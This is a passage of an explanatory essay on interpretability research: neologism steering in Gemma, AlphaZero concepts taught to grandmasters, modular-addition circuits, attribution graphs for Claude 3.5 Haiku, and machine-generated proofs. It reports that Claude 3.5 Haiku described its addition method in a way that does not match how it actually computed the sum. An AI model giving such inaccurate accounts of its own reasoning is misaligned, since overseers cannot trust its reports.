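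An earlier paper, *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), calls the method an initial proof of concept and says that the search for patterns without human guidance still needs to capture those that span several tokens.

### New words for a model's concepts

Researchers name features with ordinary English words, and English may not have the right ones. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people should invent new words for machine concepts. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation matched the positive or negative tone of reviews fairly well. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it works like the human concept, while a new word would remind them that they still have to find out whether it does.

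Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, but think the description would be too cumbersome to use in place of a name. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". In Halford's terms, the word frees capacity for relating houses to other things. Hewitt and colleagues also say that we can refer to a concept without understanding it.

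The method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers put the new word in requests such as "Give me a … answer", pair each request with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and adjust only the new word's embedding until the model prefers the first. The rest of the model stays the same, so without the new word it behaves exactly as before.

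In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for variety, then repeatedly asked Gemma, a Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, and had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number within 100 tries. When the request included the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of finding the number rose sharply.

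This experiment taught a model the human concept of variety, while another tried to capture what Gemma treats as a good answer. The researchers sampled several answers to each question, had Gemma score them, and trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When requests asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. Requests for "extremely not" good answers could lead Gemma to refuse, even when asked for a tiramisu recipe.

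A person can use this word to get answers that Gemma scores highly without knowing why they score highly. Like a summary value, the word doesn't show how much length, tone, detail or anything else contributed to the score. To find out, the person can only ask for more examples and look for common features.

#### Asking the model what the word means

A model may be able to help unpack the chunk by explaining the word that names it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma, using examples but no definitions, and then asked the model what each word meant. To check each explanation, they substituted it for the word in a request and measured whether it had the same effect.

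They tried two kinds of explanation. One was a list of synonyms. The other was a longer description, which a stronger model wrote after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word. The scores below show how far each request moved the model from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples:

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
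| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions recovered most of the effect, and single synonyms recovered much less. But a description can produce a matching score without having the same meaning. The description for wrong answers was a request for things like a random word or a random string of characters. It recovered 127 per cent of the effect, which corresponds to about 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training examples. Gibberish is different from a plausible false answer, but both can score high for wrongness.

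Some synonyms made no sense to people but still changed the model's answers. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median answer length of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

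The synonyms may also reflect how training began, because each new word started as a copy of either "accurate" or "single". The short-answer word started as "accurate", and its first synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". This possibility is a reason to trust only explanations that pass the substitution test.

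#### A word that nobody could define by reading

The most demanding concept was "likely", which describes an answer with a higher average probability under a Gemini model than a reference answer. The probability of each piece of text depends on everything before it, so the concept relates all the words in an answer, and a person can't judge it by reading. With the new word, Gemma gave such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the request included five examples instead.

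The researchers trained words for three properties at once, including short answers and answers with many numbers, then asked Gemma for all three together. The new words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39, on an average that penalises failure on any one property. For the pair "short" and "with many numbers", the two methods were about equal. The training data included requests for combinations, so Gemma didn't have to work out how to combine words it had learned separately. The advantage over examples may also depend on the model. In a separate test with the seven simple concepts, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned quite well from ten examples, while the small Gemma did far worse with examples than with the trained words.

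A person can use the single word "likely" to ask a model for a likely answer, because the model does the calculation. But they still can't say which words in an answer made it likely, or how to edit an answer to make it more likely.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because programs play far better than people and human chess knowledge is well recorded. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain concepts that chess players have no name for.

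Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

#### Finding and filtering the concepts

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered from the same position. For each concept they looked for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

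*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activation after *t* moves of the preferred continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activation after *t* moves of a worse one. A vector that satisfies this represents something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality goes the other way.

They searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They focused on two late layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games. Then they applied two filters.

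The first filter was whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier stage of AlphaZero's training that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The second filter was novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions of activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better result for every number of directions they tried.

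The first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 18 in every thousand.

#### The teaching experiment

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. First they solved puzzles to establish a baseline. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

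| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven standard errors. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so a total gain of 11 puzzles with this breakdown has a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, which still suggests a real improvement, but much less strongly.

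The larger weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no human control group. The grandmasters may have learned to look for slow or surprising moves in general, which would help with any puzzle from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level are less prone to it because they already look for moves that aren't obvious. They did include a control for the computer students, which improved much less after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games than after training on examples of a concept. The same comparison with grandmasters would have shown whether they learned a concept or AlphaZero's general style. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and call for a larger study.

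#### Examples in place of names

Schut and colleagues did not show the grandmasters a name for any concept. They doubted that existing words could describe the concepts without making them sound like familiar ideas, and they suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. They describe one concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which wouldn't help a player choose a move.

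In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The one lasting difference is the black pawn on h6, which weakens Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and has the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. A player who learned only the short description "sacrifice the queen for long-term gain" would miss this condition.

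Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. To learn more, the researchers connected the concept to named ones in a graph and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. Those links show how the concept relates to other concepts, but not how its own parts relate to each other.

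### The cost of a newly defined concept

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, researchers had already studied how new names affect readers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines "cognitive chunks" as the basic units of an explanation. A chunk could be a raw measurement or something derived from many measurements, such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases. The paper raises the question of how many chunks people can handle and whether they can handle as many complex chunks as simple ones.

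Later experiments used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) gives an example about an imaginary alien. The first rule defines a new concept, "windy", which holds if the alien is checking the news or coughing, and later rules use it. This shortens the explanation but gives readers another idea to deal with, which the researchers expected to slow them down. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) compared such definitions with longer rules and repeated variables. Across three tasks and two subject areas, new concepts consistently affected performance more than repeated variables did.

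"Windy" is a lossless summary for the later rules, since they depend only on whether one of the two conditions holds. The word may still burden readers who have just learned it and have to keep returning to its definition. This fits Halford's claim that people need practice with a chunk before it works as one unit. Naming a network's feature should therefore help most when the feature appears often. Someone who has to read 40 unfamiliar names to understand one step of a computation may gain little from them.

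### When one name can carry six variables

Suppose a concept depends on six yes/no conditions, which have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and its name either applies or doesn't. The name is a lossless summary of the conditions only if all the combinations that give it the same value have the same consequences for everything else.

Whether they do depends on what else matters to the outcome. If the outcome is yes or no and nothing else affects it, each combination leads to one of two results, so one name is always enough. Now suppose one other yes/no condition also matters. A combination can then have four different effects, because there are two possible outcomes when the other condition holds and two when it doesn't. With *k* other conditions there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ possible effects. If chance decided the outcome in every case, this is how many values a lossless name would need on average:

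| Other conditions that matter | Possible effects of a combination | Values needed for the 64 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 57 |

With three other conditions, almost every combination needs its own name, so chunking saves almost nothing. A single yes/no name works only if the six conditions affect everything else through one shared result. Rules in trained networks are more regular than chance, but researchers have to check for that regularity in each concept.

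Transformers give a particular reason to check whether a concept's name covers everything that later layers use. Each layer adds its output to a shared stream of activations instead of replacing it, so later layers can respond to a concept's parts as well as to the concept itself. If a later layer responds to "German" and "scientist" as well as "famous physicist", the name "famous physicist" leaves out part of what matters. The name also doesn't show how strongly the concept is active, which can matter too.

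Researchers could test for both problems by holding the feature's activation fixed, changing the six earlier features that feed into it, and checking whether the model's output changes. If the output stays the same, a person who knows the activation needs no other information about those six features to predict it. If it changes, they need to keep at least one of the six as a separate variable. Keeping one may be manageable, since a relation between the name, that earlier feature and the output has only three variables.

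Even a lossless name isn't enough to answer some questions. A chess player deciding whether to sacrifice the queen could use just a name for "positions where the sacrifice works". But to find out whether moving the h-pawn would spoil the plan, the player has to break the concept into its parts and relate the pawn to the other pieces.

People also have to learn when the name applies, which is harder the less regular the rule is. If all six conditions must hold, one sentence can state the rule. If the rule follows no pattern, people have to learn which of the 64 combinations of conditions count. The grandmasters saw four worked examples of each concept, which could cover at most four combinations. If they learned the concepts well enough to solve new puzzles, the rules must have been regular enough for their existing knowledge of chess to fill in the rest.

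## Following a neural network's computation step by step

A name for a concept in a network hides how the concept's parts relate, so researchers also use segmentation. They look for intermediate variables inside the network and follow them from input to answer. They call this circuit analysis, where a circuit is a part of the network that does a particular job.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. This is like adding hours on a clock that has 113 hours.

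The relation among the two numbers *a* and *b* and the answer *c* is irreducible, like the relation among distance, time and velocity. But it is only ternary, and people find it easy. Understanding how the network gets the answer is hard. Its middle layer has 512 units, and each one takes a list of 128 numbers as input.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles:

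1. It turns *a* and *b* into waves: cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the number of times the wave repeats as *a* goes from 0 to 113.
2. It combines the waves using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which it gets from the results of step 2 using another identity of the same kind. The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer.
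4. It does this for several values of *k* and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

Take a clock with only seven hours and add 5 and 4. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With *k* = 1, each hour is about 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The waves for 5 are −0.22 (cosine) and −0.97 (sine), and those for 4 are −0.90 and −0.43. Step 2 gives

cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

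sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

The angle with this cosine and sine is 102.9 degrees, which is two hours. Steps 3 and 4 then compare all seven answers:

| Answer *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
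| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

On a clock with seven hours, one wave would be enough. With 113 hours, a single wave gives the right answer a score of 1 and two wrong answers scores of 0.998, too close to tell apart reliably. The trained network used five waves, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59.

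Doing this by hand for one pair of numbers would take about 2,300 multiplications, additions and comparisons, even with a table of the waves. But a person can understand the procedure without carrying it out, because it treats every possible answer and every wave the same way. The products in step 2 can be computed one at a time, so no step has to relate more than three numbers. People are also already familiar with the intermediate variables, which are positions on a circle and the turn that combines two of them. Someone who thinks of adding as turning can also answer a question the network was not trained on, which is to find a missing *b* by starting at *c* and turning back by *a*.

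To test this account, Nanda and colleagues first looked at the combination of middle-layer units that should supply cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) for *k* = 14. They found 44.6 times the product of the cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the sines, where the identity requires the two multipliers to be equal. Scores of the form in step 3 explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's own scores, across about 1.4 million combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. When they removed the five waves, the network did no better than chance. When they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies, it did slightly better than before, which is good evidence that the account includes everything the network needs.

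#### Two procedures that fit the same answers

A formula can fit a network's answers well even if the network computes them in a different way. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares two procedures that Zhong and colleagues described in 2023. The "clock" adds the angles, as above, while the "pizza" adds the two points on the circle as if they were arrows laid end to end.

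On the seven-hour clock, 1 + 1 and 6 + 3 both give 2. The two arrows for 1 point the same way, so they add up to an arrow of length 2. The arrows for 6 and 3 point in nearly opposite directions, so they add up to an arrow of length only 0.45. A pizza network's score for the right answer therefore depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, which makes no difference on the clock.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that overall fit can't settle which procedure a network uses. The clock formula explained 81 per cent of the variance in the scores of an artificial pizza network, and the pizza formula explained the same share for an artificial clock network. A better test is whether the score for the right answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. Researchers have the same problem when they try to identify which strategies people use.

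Later work has found the waves in other networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports them in every training run from a random start, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image-generating network that learned to add pictures of numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses a single mechanism to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it apparently adds 6 and 8 in base ten instead of going round a circle of twelve months. The mechanism uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. According to the article, a single name like "addition" suggests one self-contained mechanism, when there are several that interact.

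### Attribution graphs

Modular addition is one task with an exact rule. To follow a language model through ordinary text, researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Each graph covers a single prompt and the next piece of text the model produces:

1. **Train a substitute.** Besides its attention heads, a transformer has layers that process information at one position in the text. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to copy what those layers do. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few of its features at a time.
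2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers add an error term wherever the substitute differs from the original. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine the positions each word draws information from. On that prompt, the output is now exactly the original model's.
3. **Draw the links.** The nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. A link's strength is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by a weight. The links into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this total passes a threshold.
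4. **Prune.** An algorithm removes the nodes and links that have little influence on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20 per cent.
5. **Group by hand.** The researchers name the remaining features and combine related ones into larger nodes, which they call supernodes.
6. **Test.** They change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

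Step 3 makes the graph easier to read. Because the links' effects are added together, a reader can consider the links one at a time without missing any joint effect except at the threshold. But this holds only for one prompt, and the same feature may get its input from quite different places in another.

Step 5 uses chunking within a segment. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", and each normally responds to it in a different context. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, and the three features fed the same later nodes, so the researchers treated them as one.

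This grouping passes the test for a lossless summary if the later steps depend only on the group's total. Ameisen and colleagues generally require only that a group's members promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. This is a weaker condition, because two features can push in the same direction with very different strengths. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method did everything they needed. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their hand-drawn diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts they consider uninteresting but necessary, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is about maths.

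Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples all come from these successes. Even in these cases, they say, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours.

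#### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

People usually add 36 and 59 by working out 6 + 9 = 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two main pathways running in parallel:

| | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Near 36; near 60 | Ends in 6; ends in 9 |
| Combined feature | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
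| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Many answers fit each result alone, but 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Every feature has a meaning people can understand, and the combined features resemble entries in a memorised addition table.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs those combined features. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is above a threshold. A single feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these two sums give the feature the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs have the same combined total. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must be too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A general feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs an intermediate step.

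To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activation of some of the model's features. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the correct tens digit. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Suppressing either the approximate pathway or the last-digit pathway left the other mostly intact.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in other kinds of text, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to produce the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. So the intermediate variable has the same meaning in both places, which makes it worth learning.

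When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method that people use. A model learns to explain sums from explanations in its training data, and it learns to do them through a separate process. People who want to follow a network's steps therefore can't rely on its own description of them.

### Too many steps

Segmentation doesn't help a person if there are more steps than they can follow. Even for a short prompt, an attribution graph can have millions of links. After pruning, it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Ameisen and colleagues show what further pruning costs for one prompt, another acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for:

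| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A table like this is one way to detect the problem. In modular addition, five waves explained 95 per cent of the variance. Here, a graph short enough to read in one sitting leaves out a third or more of what matters, and a more complete one has hundreds of parts. Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding, and they suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. They may be right, since Shannon's counting argument shows that most functions have no short procedure. But larger or better sets of features might shorten the graphs.

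Researchers can also shorten the path by merging steps. The average path from a word in the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with an ordinary transcoder for each layer, and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the cross-layer transcoder replaced a seven-step chain, in which features for Copenhagen activated one another, with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it omits features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the longer graph showed. If this also happens in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

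Researchers could test whether people can use a graph by showing it to them, changing the prompt, and asking them to predict the new answer. Counting the graph's nodes doesn't show this. If people with the graph do no better than people without it, the graph has too many steps for them or the wrong ones. Ameisen and colleagues ran no such experiment and leave readers to judge whether the groupings make sense.

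### Intermediate variables without a familiar meaning

A short procedure can still be unreadable if its intermediate variables don't correspond to anything people know. For several years, modular multiplication seemed to be an example. Networks learned it as well as they learned addition, but when researchers broke the networks' activity down into waves, they found nearly all frequencies and no pattern they could follow.

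*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of waves. On a seven-hour clock, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Modulo 7, 5 equals 3⁵ and 4 equals 3⁴, so you can multiply them by adding the exponents, 5 + 4 = 9. The powers of 3 repeat after six, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. This matches the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent instead of size, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to add angles for multiplication too. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. Readers who don't know this concept have to learn it first, but they need only one table to do so.

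So researchers can show that a description of an intermediate variable works, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. They can check a description by using it to predict when a feature will be active on inputs they haven't looked at. Ameisen and colleagues could check every case for addition of two numbers below 100, because there are only 10,000. They found many mistakes in the names they had given features based on samples of text. For example, they had taken the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5". Both descriptions predict that the feature will be active on 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one predicts that it will be active on 37 + 58, which also makes 95. They expect worse mistakes with topics like a model's refusals, where nobody can list every case.

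Some of the features are also too narrow to match the step a person would describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that were each active on some. Larger transcoders had narrower features. A person has to group these features by hand to get the single step "say 'during'".

### Parts left out

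A few readable steps may still leave out what matters most. Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can show which word the model drew on but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

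Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this missing part in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. How strongly one position attends to another depends on products of features, one from each position, so they list the pairs that contribute most. In the first example, one such pair linked a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle at "Sally" with a matching feature at the second "Aunt". When they removed the name feature from this calculation in the relevant attention heads, the model stopped producing "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. For multiple-choice questions, they found features for correct answers that attracted attention. Each pair is a ternary relation (two features and their effect on attention), which a person can easily grasp, but there are far more pairs than features. The method also doesn't automatically find the features that make a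 model ignore a position.

Missing attention is hard to detect from the graph, because the graph still reproduces the model's output exactly. Other omissions appear as error terms, which feed into later nodes but can't be traced back to their causes. Error terms sometimes make up most of the graph. When the researchers gave the model a request for malicious software written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't find out what led the model to refuse.

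The overall errors are also large:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model: error in copying the layers | 11.5% |
| Largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku: error in copying the layers | 21.7% |
| Small model's next word matched when the transcoder replaces the layers, with no corrections | 50% |

The last figure comes from prompts that the small model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it would be higher on easy text.

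Third, a graph of active features omits inactive ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default in conversations. When a question names somebody famous, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the first group, and so the model answers. The graph can't show this suppression. Lindsey and colleagues discovered it by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model made up a sport for him.

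Changing features inside the model is the most general way to detect an omission, because a complete account should predict the results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of many such changes on the corrected substitute and on the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew quickly in later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about one step than about a long chain of them, which is a serious problem because the method is meant to link steps together. Lindsey and colleagues accept that failing to find dangerous reasoning in a model with their method would be only modest reassurance.

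Other researchers can now look for these failures with *circuit-tracer*, a free program on PyPI. It builds attribution graphs for any model that has trained transcoders and lets users change features to test them.

### Proofs written by a machine

Mathematical proofs also divide an argument into small steps. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of computing on average. Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones.

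The proofs don't record what happened inside the network, so they can't show how the network found them. But they let us tell an incomplete explanation from a complete one that is hard to understand, which is difficult with a circuit. If an expert can't understand a proof that Lean has accepted, a missing step can't be the reason. The proof must have too many steps, use intermediate results that mean nothing to the reader, or be badly written.

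Lean has checked only some of them. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. An earlier, smaller release was checked more fully. In August, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had published solutions to ten long-standing problems, with Lean versions that contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

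Even after a complete check, people still have to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians meant by the problem, decide whether the result is new or important, and understand it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This is one reader's reaction within days of the release, and it may be due more to the writing than to the mathematics. OpenAI had people edit at least one manuscript, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read.

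Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said a person who had proved the Riemann result would immediately win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It also describes an open letter in which more than two dozen Fields medallists warned that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, another medallist, shared a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics. The statement called OpenAI's release a show of power, not scholarship, and urged a return to science centred on human understanding. OpenAI says it will fund workshops on understanding such results.

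A simple theorem shows how checking differs from understanding. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. You can prove this with two easy checks, that 1 = 1² and that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². You can also draw *n*² dots as a square and notice that the next odd number of dots fits exactly around two of its sides and the corner between them. A reader with this picture can guess that even numbers fit around a rectangle in the same way, so the first *n* of them add up to *n*(*n* + 1). The two checks don't suggest this result. Similarly, a child who can check a proportion by dividing may not know how to find a missing number in one.

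Lean could help test whether mathematicians have this second kind of understanding. After the mathematicians study a machine's proof, researchers could ask them which assumptions the proof needs, or whether its method would work for a related problem. The researchers could then remove an assumption or change the statement and see whether Lean still accepts the proof. This is much like changing a feature inside a network to see whether an account of its circuit predicts the result, except that Lean's check has no error terms.
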